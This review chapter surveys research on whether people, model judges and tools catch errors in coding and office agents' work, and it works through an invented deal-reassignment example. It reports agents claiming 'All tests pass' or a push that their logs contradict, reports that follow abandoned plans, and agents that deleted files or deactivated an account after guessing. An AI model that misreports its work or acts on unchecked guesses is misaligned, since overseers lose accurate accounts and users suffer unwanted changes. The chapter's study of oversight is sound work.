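A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a program's files and runs commands on them. Its work is easier to study than a web agent's because the log records each file and command, and running tests often shows whether the result is right. Studies of coding agents therefore provide the best evidence on how much of an agent's work its report covers and whether people with more expertise catch more of the agent's errors, both of which affect the office worker.

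### How much of the work a report mentions

Unlike the Whyline's answers, which were computed from a recording of the program, a coding agent's report is written by a model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs in a public collection of 5,851 sessions recorded while developers worked on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

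Their first measure is omission, the share of actions in the log that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

The second is recoverability. A language model reads only the report and lists the actions it implies, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running a command. The researchers then compare how often each type occurs in this list and in the log. Precision is the share of the list that matches the log, and recall is the share of the log that the list covers:

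recoverability = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct the dates in an exported file. The agent takes ten actions, then reports that it corrected the date format and updated the settings, and that all tests pass. These three claims refer to two changed files and one command.

| Type of action | In the log | Listed from the report |
|---|---|---|
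| Reading a file | 5 | 0 |
| Changing a file | 3 | 2 |
| Running a command | 2 | 1 |

Omission is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.3, so recoverability is 0.46. Neither omission nor recoverability distinguishes harmless omissions from serious ones. The developer doesn't need a list of the files the agent only read, but would want to know about the third file it changed.

In the real sessions, reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. A model given only the report could recover about a fifth of the log on average (recoverability 0.20). It was told not to add actions just because an agent would plausibly have taken them. A developer could probably reconstruct more, because they would assume that the agent had read a file before changing it.

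The 9.4% is a poor measure of how well a report informs its reader. Some omission is inevitable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The method also matches each claim to at most one action, so four claims can cover at most four of 59 actions, or 7%, even if one of them is "I updated all twelve templates".

More worryingly, reports omitted about as much when the work was good as when it was poor. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a reader can't use the amount of detail in a report to decide which runs to check.

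### "All tests pass"

In one report in the collection, the agent wrote "All tests pass," but its log showed that it had searched through the test files and never run a test. In another, the agent said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command.

About a third of all claims were about outcomes. Users probably most want to rely on these, but a log can support them only if the agent checked the outcome. The office worker would face the same problem if the agent reported that all customers now have the right owner but never reopened the list after saving.

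Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. For each session, the researchers calculated

drift = (share of the report that fits the plan) − (share of the report that fits the log)

A part of the report "fits" the plan or the log if the same types of action appear there in the same order, even with other actions in between. Suppose an agent planned to read a file, change it and run the tests, but only read and changed files. If it reports that it changed the file and that the tests pass, the whole report fits the plan and half of it fits the log, so drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

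Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift was zero. When agents followed their plans exactly, their reports tended to be closer to the log. The further they departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The lengths of the plan, log and report did not explain this. Part of the correlation may still come from the scoring, because a log with few types of action will match both the plan and the report poorly. But if the finding holds, users learn little from a report's agreement with the plan, since the model wrote both.

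The researchers also tried to measure how many claims were true, but failed. They had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found 67% of these claims supported, while the human coder found 36%. In 37 cases the model accepted a claim that the human rejected, and the reverse happened only seven times. The 99 claims were chosen to include a mix of the model's verdicts, so neither percentage is a rate for reports in general. The disagreement is still a reason to be cautious about having a second model check the first one's report.

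### Models as judges of web-agent runs

Researchers already use models to grade web agents because human graders are slow and expensive. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve such judges with experts who had labeled 1,302 runs by four models that are now old. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted had failed. The judges did better on simple tasks in ServiceNow, a business application, where 77% to 100% of the runs they accepted had succeeded. On longer tasks in the same application, this fell to between 43% and 67%.

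WebJudge, the judge for the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, did better in its original test, where it agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. It picks out the main points of the request and judges from the most relevant screenshots. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) later tested WebJudge, an older judge called WebVoyager and their own Universal Verifier on two new sets of runs by a small Microsoft agent, one of 140 runs and one of 106. The table gives the results for each set.

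| Judge | Failed runs it accepted | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original model | 45% and 60% | 24% and 12% |
| WebJudge, original model | 22% and 40% | 33% and 12% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7% and 26% | 57% and 29% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |

The Universal Verifier lists the requirements from the request alone, before it processes the run, so the agent's actions can't influence them. It finds the best screenshots for each requirement and gives them more weight than the agent's statements. A separate pass checks for actions nobody requested, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart.

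This judge could help users avoid accepting failed runs, but it would also raise many false alarms. When human graders saw its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Some graders may have deferred to the judge instead of finding an error they had missed. Reviewers can also disagree about the right verdict. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts for *AgentRewardBench* had marked as successful and, using their own guidelines, judged eight to be failures.

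*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder test. People recorded themselves doing pairs of similar computer tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions, so each wrong example shows competent work on a slightly different request. On the difficult examples, the best judge, GPT-5.5, accepted 72% of the correct recordings and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, for an average of 81%. Its average on the simpler examples was 93%. Newer models may do better. Another model, which judged the recordings without seeing any instructions, called almost 99% of both the correct and the wrong ones successful. Finished work, like a reasonable process in a trace, can look convincing even when it is wrong, unless someone compares it with the request.

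Judges are worst at noticing unwanted side effects. In one *AgentHorizon* example, the recording included an unrequested update to a Slack channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording and GPT-5.5 rejected it. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 runs from the earlier benchmark. Language models that wrote out their judgments scored 84% to 90% at detecting agents that repeated themselves, but only 27% to 34% at detecting side effects, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The exact figures are uncertain because few of the runs had side effects and the judges saw no screenshots. This is the most serious weakness for the office worker, because people are also unlikely to find such changes.

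It is less clear how much an agent's confident report misleads the judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) argues that judges take confident closing language as evidence in cases of "false success", where an agent claims to have finished but the state of the system contradicts it. However, the same judges did little better than guessing in a test environment where agents wrote no closing message. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomized whether judges of coding work saw the agent's final message and found no detectable average effect on how often they accepted failed code. These judges could read the code, which may have made the message less important.

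Li also found that judges accepted failed code more often when it came from more capable agents. The comparison was observational, but the result makes sense if better agents leave fewer obvious mistakes. A judge that works well with today's agent may therefore need retesting when the agent improves.

Ordinary software that reads the result directly can check an agent's work more accurately than a model judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that inspected the application's state agreed with human graders on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a model judge using the same checklist. But someone has to write such a program for each kind of task, and it can check only the requirements its author thought of.

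### Programming skill and silent errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers notice when a coding agent has made a mistake. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and had at least basic knowledge of Python. Each used an agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up members' charges. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had a silent error, and two had a visible one. Participants had a written list of requirements, and the researchers told them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

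Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The paper gives no comparable rate for visible errors but reports that participants readily identified them. Visible errors made the checks fail, a comment explained the fault, and participants could not move on until the checks passed, so even careless users had to deal with them.

Expertise helped, but left a large gap:

| Self-rated Python skill | Participants | Silent errors fixed |
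|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

The percentages are rough because there were so few beginners and advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so confidence was of little use as a warning.

Most people did some checking, but often not the kind that could reveal the error. They tested something specific to the requirements in 40 of the 71 tasks, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the error. They did not understand the evidence in five of those 35 tasks, but they recognized the error in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. Two more fixes came from other kinds of checking.

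In the task about charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of the twelve people with this error fixed it. Another function was meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged classes when one began just as the other ended. Only one of twelve people fixed that error. Like the error in the shop's free-shipping rule, it appears only at the exact boundary, so a user who tests ordinary values will miss it.

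After the first three tasks, participants saw how they had done. They fixed 28% of the silent errors before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They did not check more often, and their confidence hardly changed, but their checks were better targeted. This fits Panko's argument that people need feedback to learn how often they are wrong, although practice could also explain the improvement.

The benefit of seeing a mistake may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people had the second sequence, so this needs a larger test. If the result holds, one correct result after a mistake could make the office worker less careful again.

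### How experienced developers decide what to check

Professional developers have more experience than most of these participants but less time for each piece of code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

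The developers oversaw agents by setting limits before a task, working out a plan with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched agents work, partly because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to test. Some still read and approved every line if the code would become part of a larger system.

When reviewing, they also relied on four shortcuts:

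- **Trusting the plan.** They treated a good plan as evidence of good work. One looked at the plan and the result and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." But the agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps.
- **Trusting the tests.** They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several knew that this depends on the quality of the tests, and every silent error in the Python experiment had passed its checks.
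- **Skimming.** They looked over summaries, explanations and parts of the code for anything odd. This can catch an unnecessary function, but not something missing that the reader never thought about.
- **Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas.** One developer, faced with a software library they had never used, said, "I usually will have to trust the model."

As the last shortcut shows, a senior developer working in a new programming language is in some ways a beginner again, and may check less when checking matters most. One such developer did review every line of a feature in a language they had not known a month earlier, and thought the lines "looked legit".

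These interviews record what people said they did and don't measure how many errors they missed, but they suggest that knowing how agents fail is not enough to make people check thoroughly. The developers took shortcuts because a full review would have used up much of the time they hoped to save. Reviewing is also slower when someone else wrote the code. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size first spent quite a while working out the agent's code. Each correction also creates more work, because the agent may change other parts of the code while fixing the one the developer mentioned.

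### Showing the changes beside the messages

Better tools can make up for some of this. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for people who develop coding agents. The debugger shows a run as two conversations, one between the agent program and the model and one between the program and its tools, with a one-sentence summary of each message. A third panel shows how the project's files changed during the run.

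Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates examined recorded runs, half with AgentStepper and half by searching the ordinary logs in a code editor. Both groups understood the runs about equally well, scoring 67% with the tool and 64% without it. The difference was much larger when they had to find a bug in the agent program, which they did in 6 of 10 attempts with the tool and 2 of 12 without it. Only eleven people made these attempts, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

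In one bug, similar to the shopping cart that held fewer items than the trace listed, a tool reported that it had changed the code, but the file had stayed the same. The messages alone didn't show this. Users of AgentStepper could see that no file had changed, which is probably why three of five found the bug, compared with one of the six people who had only the logs.

Participants knew that each run had failed because of a bug, and they only had to find the cause, not decide whether the work was acceptable. The result is therefore better evidence that seeing the actual changes helps people who already suspect a problem than that it helps people notice one unprompted.

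### From programmers to office workers

The figures for omission may not apply to web agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for logs from other kinds of agents to repeat their analysis, but one collection they inspected contained no text written by the agent, and they did not process another in time. A web agent's log is full of clicks and scrolling that nobody needs to read about, so its report could omit a larger share of the actions and still be useful. For the office worker, the share of changed records that the report identifies would be a better measure.

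Programmers also have tools that many office workers lack. They can usually compare each file with its earlier version, run tests and return to an older copy. AgentStepper depends on comparing file versions. In a web application, the closest equivalent to a passing test may be the "Saved" message, which confirms only that the application accepted the change.

The finding about programming skill is harder to apply to the office worker. Programming skill presumably helped people read the code and think of a test that would expose errors. Reassigning customers requires different knowledge, and the office worker may be an expert in it. Like the accountants who checked spreadsheets, a worker who knows the customers might notice errors that others would miss, such as an important customer assigned to the wrong owner.

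But the participants in the Python experiment had written requirements, while the office worker may never have decided what should happen to dormant customers. The worker also needs to know how to look for mistakes, for example by searching for customers still assigned to the departing colleague. Using agents more often is unlikely to teach this, since frequent users did no better in the experiment.

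## Changes to records in business web applications

An office worker can check a batch of changed records by opening a few of them, or by searching the application for records that the agent should have changed. These methods find different errors, as an invented example shows. The errors in the example resemble ones that researchers have seen agents make or have warned about.

### An invented run: 31 matching deals, 25 changed

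A salesperson has left the company, and an office worker asks an agent to reassign the salesperson's deals that are due to close this quarter to a colleague. In sales software, a deal is a sale still under negotiation, with an owner and an expected closing date. The agent filters the list by the old owner and closing dates from October 1 to December 31, which gives 31 deals, shown 25 per page. It ticks the box that selects everything on the page, changes the owner and saves. It never opens the second page, so the other six deals are still assigned to the former employee.

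The company's fiscal quarter ends on December 26. Two of the 25 deals the agent changed close on December 29 and 30, so they belong to the next quarter and the agent should not have changed them. The six deals on the second page all close by December 26, so the agent should have changed those. A correct run would have changed 29 deals, and the agent changed 23 of them.

The worker didn't know that the application also emails the customer whenever a deal changes owner. The agent reports, "Done. All 25 deals closing this quarter now belong to the new owner."

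| Where the worker looks | Six deals left out | Two deals from the next quarter | 25 emails to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | No sign, since "all 25" sounds complete | No sign, since the agent wrote "this quarter" | No sign |
| Trace | "1–25 of 31" at the foot of one screenshot | A filter that ends on December 31 | No sign, because the application sent them |
| Final screen | "25 deals updated" | Two ordinary-looking dates among 25 | No sign |
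| Application's change history | No entry, because nothing happened to these deals | Two entries that look like the other 23 | At best, entries in a separate email log |

Of these records, only the trace contains a clue to the missing deals. Anyone who notices "1–25 of 31" can understand it, but the filter's end date will look wrong only to someone who knows when the fiscal quarter ends.

### Opening a few records or searching for the rest

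Suppose the worker opens five of the 25 changed deals at random. The check fails if both wrong deals are among the 20 that stay unopened. The chance of this is 20/25 for the first wrong deal and then 19/24 for the second, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (20 × 19) / (25 × 24) ≈ 37%

Opening eight deals would raise this to 55%, and the worker would have to open 17 to get above 90%. Even these figures hold only if the worker recognizes December 29 as a wrong date.

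A sample of the changed deals cannot include the six that the agent left out. The worker can find those six with one search for deals that still belong to the departed colleague and close by December 26, which should return nothing. Sorting the changed deals by closing date finds the other two almost as quickly, because they appear at the bottom.

The search works because it starts from what the worker wanted instead of from what the agent did. The worker should therefore not reuse the agent's filter, which would still show these six deals but would miss any deal it had excluded, such as one filed under the colleague's former surname.

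Opening a few records still helps, because the user can quickly spot an error that affects every record. If the agent had chosen the wrong new owner, the user would see it in the first deal they opened.

### How often agents get business records right

Some tests of agents on business software would catch every wrong or missing change in the run above. *LegacyWorld* (2026) tests agents that operate older business programs through the screen. In its patient-record tasks, a run passes only if the database has the intended changes and no others, whatever the agent reported. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final records in 507 business cases with a known correct state, and also checks for duplicates and changes to unrelated records.

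Even the best agents still fail many such tests. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and customer support. Its three authors work at Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. A task counted as successful only if the agent passed every check that applied, including checks on its actions, its reply and the final records. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded on 83.6% of tasks, and the two weakest each succeeded on 64.3%.

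Grading only the agents' replies would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for the four systems that the researchers compared in this way. In one run, the agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice but passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order. The duplicate showed up only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

An agent's past success on a task is also a weak reason not to check its work the next time. Over three rounds, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed an average of 85.5% of tasks per round, but only 78.2% of tasks in all three rounds.

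Omissions and mistakes in the requested work may be a bigger problem than forbidden actions. In 165 of the tasks, the agent had to avoid doing or changing something. Across all systems, agents respected these limits in 91.2% of attempts but passed every check in only 66.8%. In almost three-quarters of the failed attempts, the agent broke no prohibition but omitted or made a mistake in something the task required. The checks cover only the prohibitions the benchmark's designers thought of, so they may miss other side effects.

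*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 124 combinations of model, agent software and tool set on 420 tasks, written in Chinese and set in an imaginary company with 75 employees. The median success rate was 67.9% overall. It was 83.8% for single direct requests, 71.8% when a later step depended on an earlier result, and 56.6% for tasks that combined elements such as filtering, conditions and totals. Reassigning the deals would probably belong in the hardest group.

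In both benchmarks, agents change records by calling functions directly. An agent working in a browser can fail in additional ways, such as not finding the button for the next page. UiPath, a company that sells automation software, tested agents on imitations of websites including Salesforce, SAP and Workday. The agents used models from 2025 and completed only 9% to 17% of the complex tasks, so this result is weak evidence about today's agents. But one cause of failure was the same as in the example. When agents had to repeat a procedure for many items, they often lost track and either repeated steps or left items out.

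Human testers who had never used the applications also fell short on UiPath's complex tasks, completing 61% of them. Some of the tasks required unusual skills, such as writing data in a programming format, but doing the work by hand clearly doesn't guarantee that every record will be right.

### Unrequested changes and the application's own rules

Agents seem to make few changes that are completely unrelated to the request. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent that typed commands changed something in 9 of 465 tasks that asked only for information, and one that used ready-made tools did so in 2 of 466. However, the benchmark's checks could not detect duplicates, and an unintended change in its test systems affected only one record. In a real company, automatic rules can turn one change into several.

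The 25 emails in the example come from such a rule. The agent did nothing unusual to send them, so a count of its unrequested actions would be zero. Neither the worker nor the agent could expect the emails without knowing how the company has set up its software.

### Switches and guesses

Some controls do opposite things depending on how they are already set. In *WebSP-Eval*, Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 200 security and privacy tasks, such as turning off marketing cookies, on 28 live websites. They tried many of the on/off settings from both starting positions. The models tended to click a setting even when it was already correct. Many of them failed more than 45% of the tasks that involved an on/off switch. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 82.5% of all tasks without being told where to find the setting. In one run, an older model was asked to sign out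 of Pinterest and deactivated the account instead.

Suppose the sales software had a checkbox for emailing customers about a new owner, and the worker asked the agent not to notify anyone. Clicking the box would turn the emails off if it was ticked, but on if somebody had already cleared it. A trace that records only "clicked 'Email customers'" would be the same in both cases, so the worker needs to see the box after the click.

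The agent's mistake about the quarter was a guess, and older agents, at least, tended to guess. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on desktop tasks designed to go wrong if the agent went ahead. In 30 of the tasks, the request was ambiguous or lacked important information. One asked the agent to run "a script" that tidied a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading its contents, and that script deleted all the files.

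On average, the models tried to proceed on their own assumptions in 74% of the ambiguous tasks, and in 43% they completed the unwanted action. Across the whole benchmark, which also included harmful and impossible requests, telling the agents to stop and reflect before acting lowered the share of tasks in which they pressed ahead from 81% to 61%. Newer models may guess less, but an agent can't ask what "this quarter" means unless it realizes that the company may have its own calendar.

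### What people new to agents notice

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) studied 31 people who had never used an agent. They were students and workers from various fields, and 25 had at least a bachelor's degree. Each tried two tasks, such as planning a holiday, making slides or budgeting, with the commercial agents Operator and Manus.

Fourteen people encountered at least one agent error, and many did not realize it. Operator tended to freeze without a message, and users blamed the website, their own computer or themselves. If people can miss that an agent has stopped working, they are unlikely to suspect a problem when a run ends with "25 deals updated." Despite the errors, most of the average usability ratings were good or excellent.

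The logs were long but of limited help. Some people ignored them because they cared only about the result. Others wanted to follow the agent's work but had trouble finding the important steps in text that went by too fast. One participant saw "clicking element" and couldn't tell whether it was jargon or a sign that something had gone wrong.

People questioned results that clashed with what they knew. One doubted that a rental car could cost $10 a day, and another noticed that Manus had made up courses. A deal's closing date of December 29 would look plausible even if it were wrong, so users would have no such reason to question it.

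Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, asked 20 employees of a large technology company what they would want from a browser agent. A researcher secretly played the agent on a shopping or holiday-rental website, and in one task deliberately chose the wrong option. Participants generally did not expect to watch a real agent closely, because doing so would save them little time, but several pointed out that they could easily miss an error if they weren't watching. One said that seeing the agent scroll would have shown that it had looked at only six rentals. The "1–25 of 31" in the invented run is a similar clue.

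These two studies show what people found difficult and what they wanted, but neither measured how often people accepted wrong work or involved checking changed business records. Wu and colleagues' test of Trace2Flow came closer because it used rows that an agent had added to a Google Sheet, but its participants already used agents at least weekly.

### AgentTrace: a list of what the agent changed

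Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and extend with add-ons called skills. The participants were 20 to 38 years old and ranged from non-technical users to experts. Twelve knew that skills could be risky but had no clear idea what a skill could do. Several non-technical participants would have had a friend or a paid helper install the agent, and trusted the helper's judgment over their own.

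People at all levels of expertise worried about changes they wouldn't notice. One said that "afterward I may have no idea what else it changed." Another wanted a summary of what was still there after the run, which is different from a log of everything that happened.

The researchers then designed AgentTrace, a mock-up with five views of a finished run. The views show the order of events, the files and services the agent touched, the permissions and account it used, what prompted each action, and which changes remain. Twelve other people, some of them technically experienced, reviewed three prepared runs both with AgentTrace and with an ordinary summary and simplified log.

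| Average result | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the plan for cleaning up, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

For someone who has to repair an agent's work, the most useful result is that people made better clean-up plans with AgentTrace. They more often named the specific files and settings to check, whereas with the summary they made vague suggestions such as uninstalling the program.

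The comparison favors AgentTrace, though, because many of the questions were about lasting changes, and AgentTrace had a view that listed them. Every run contained something risky, so the study could not show whether people would also become suspicious of harmless runs. The prepared runs were software tasks on a personal computer, such as getting a Python project to work.

For the deals, a list of lasting changes would show all 25 ownership changes. It would also show the emails if the application reported them to the tool. It would leave out the six deals on the second page unless it also listed records that matched the agent's filter but did not change.

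### Change histories and the cost of undoing

Many business applications keep a change history that lists each edit with its time, the old and new values, and the account that made it. For the 25 changed deals, the history keeps the old owner's name, which the reassignment removed from the deals themselves. The application writes the history, so it doesn't depend on the model's description of the run.

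If the agent worked in the office worker's own browser session, the history may list all 25 changes under the worker's name, mixed with edits the worker made by hand. Giving the agent its own account would separate its changes from the worker's and let an administrator block the agent without locking out the worker.

Undoing the run is harder than it looks, because the application also emails a customer when a deal goes back to its old owner.

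| What happens | Changes of owner | Emails in total |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does the task correctly | 29 | 29 |
| The worker corrects only the eight wrong or missing deals | 25 + 8 | 33 |
| The worker undoes everything, and the agent then does it correctly | 25 + 25 + 29 | 79 |

A button that undoes the whole run could therefore annoy far more customers than the original mistake did. Moving only the two deals back would still send those customers an email naming a contact who has left the company. The worker might do better to leave those deals where they are and ask the sales manager, or to have an administrator switch off the emails before moving them back.

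Restoring an earlier copy of the deals might avoid the emails, but it would also erase anything the new owner has entered since. If the new owner has already raised the price on one deal, the worker should change back only the owner on that record.

The errors are much easier to correct if the worker catches them before the agent saves. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues consistently wanted an agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, and one wanted to hear nothing until the final click. Unlike a generic "Save changes?" prompt, a useful confirmation at that point would show the worker that the agent had selected 25 of 31 matching deals with closing dates up to December 31, and that saving would email 25 customers.

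A trial run could supply those numbers. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on a digital copy of a company's systems. In most of its tasks, the copy blocks every change but records exactly what the agent tried to do. An office could use such a copy to show the worker a list of proposed changes before any customer gets an email. The list would include the emails only if the copy also reproduced the company's automatic rules that send them.

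### Who in the company can check

Other people may be better placed than the office worker to find some of these errors. Someone in finance would recognize the wrong end date immediately. The sales manager might notice that six deals are missing from the new owner's forecast. The administrator who set up the automatic emails knows about them but has probably never heard of the agent's task.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies put too much of the responsibility for overseeing agents on individual users. They say users can step in effectively only if they know what an agent can do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Developers often add pause buttons and approval requests without giving users enough knowledge to use them well.

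Passi and Singh recommend that organizations decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access, inspect its records, demand a new run or dispute a result. These people also need time to do this, and the organization should secure its right to see the logs before something goes wrong. In the example, sales operations could check the agent's filter, an administrator could review the automatic rules, and the worker could search for leftover deals afterwards. That may be more effort than moving 31 deals by hand, but it makes more sense if the company will use the agent for every departure.

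The recommendations draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, and Passi and Singh did not test them in an office. One case from the laboratory still applies well to office work. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent measured one fly and reported its speed as the whole group's. By chance, the numbers were close enough to count as correct, and the team discovered the shortcut only by looking at how the agent had reached them.

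A wrong filter can also select the right records by chance. If none of the departed colleague's deals had closed between December 27 and 31, the calendar quarter and the fiscal quarter would have selected the same deals. Anyone checking the records would have found the dates correct, and the mistake would have stayed in the instructions until the next time somebody left. Someone who knows the fiscal calendar could prevent this by reviewing the filter once, just as a colleague could review a recorded script before others reused it.

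Without such arrangements, people are likely to blame the worker who typed the request. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people who are blamed for failures that others helped cause. The worker did not choose the page size or set up the emails, but the change history may still list all 25 changes under the worker's name.
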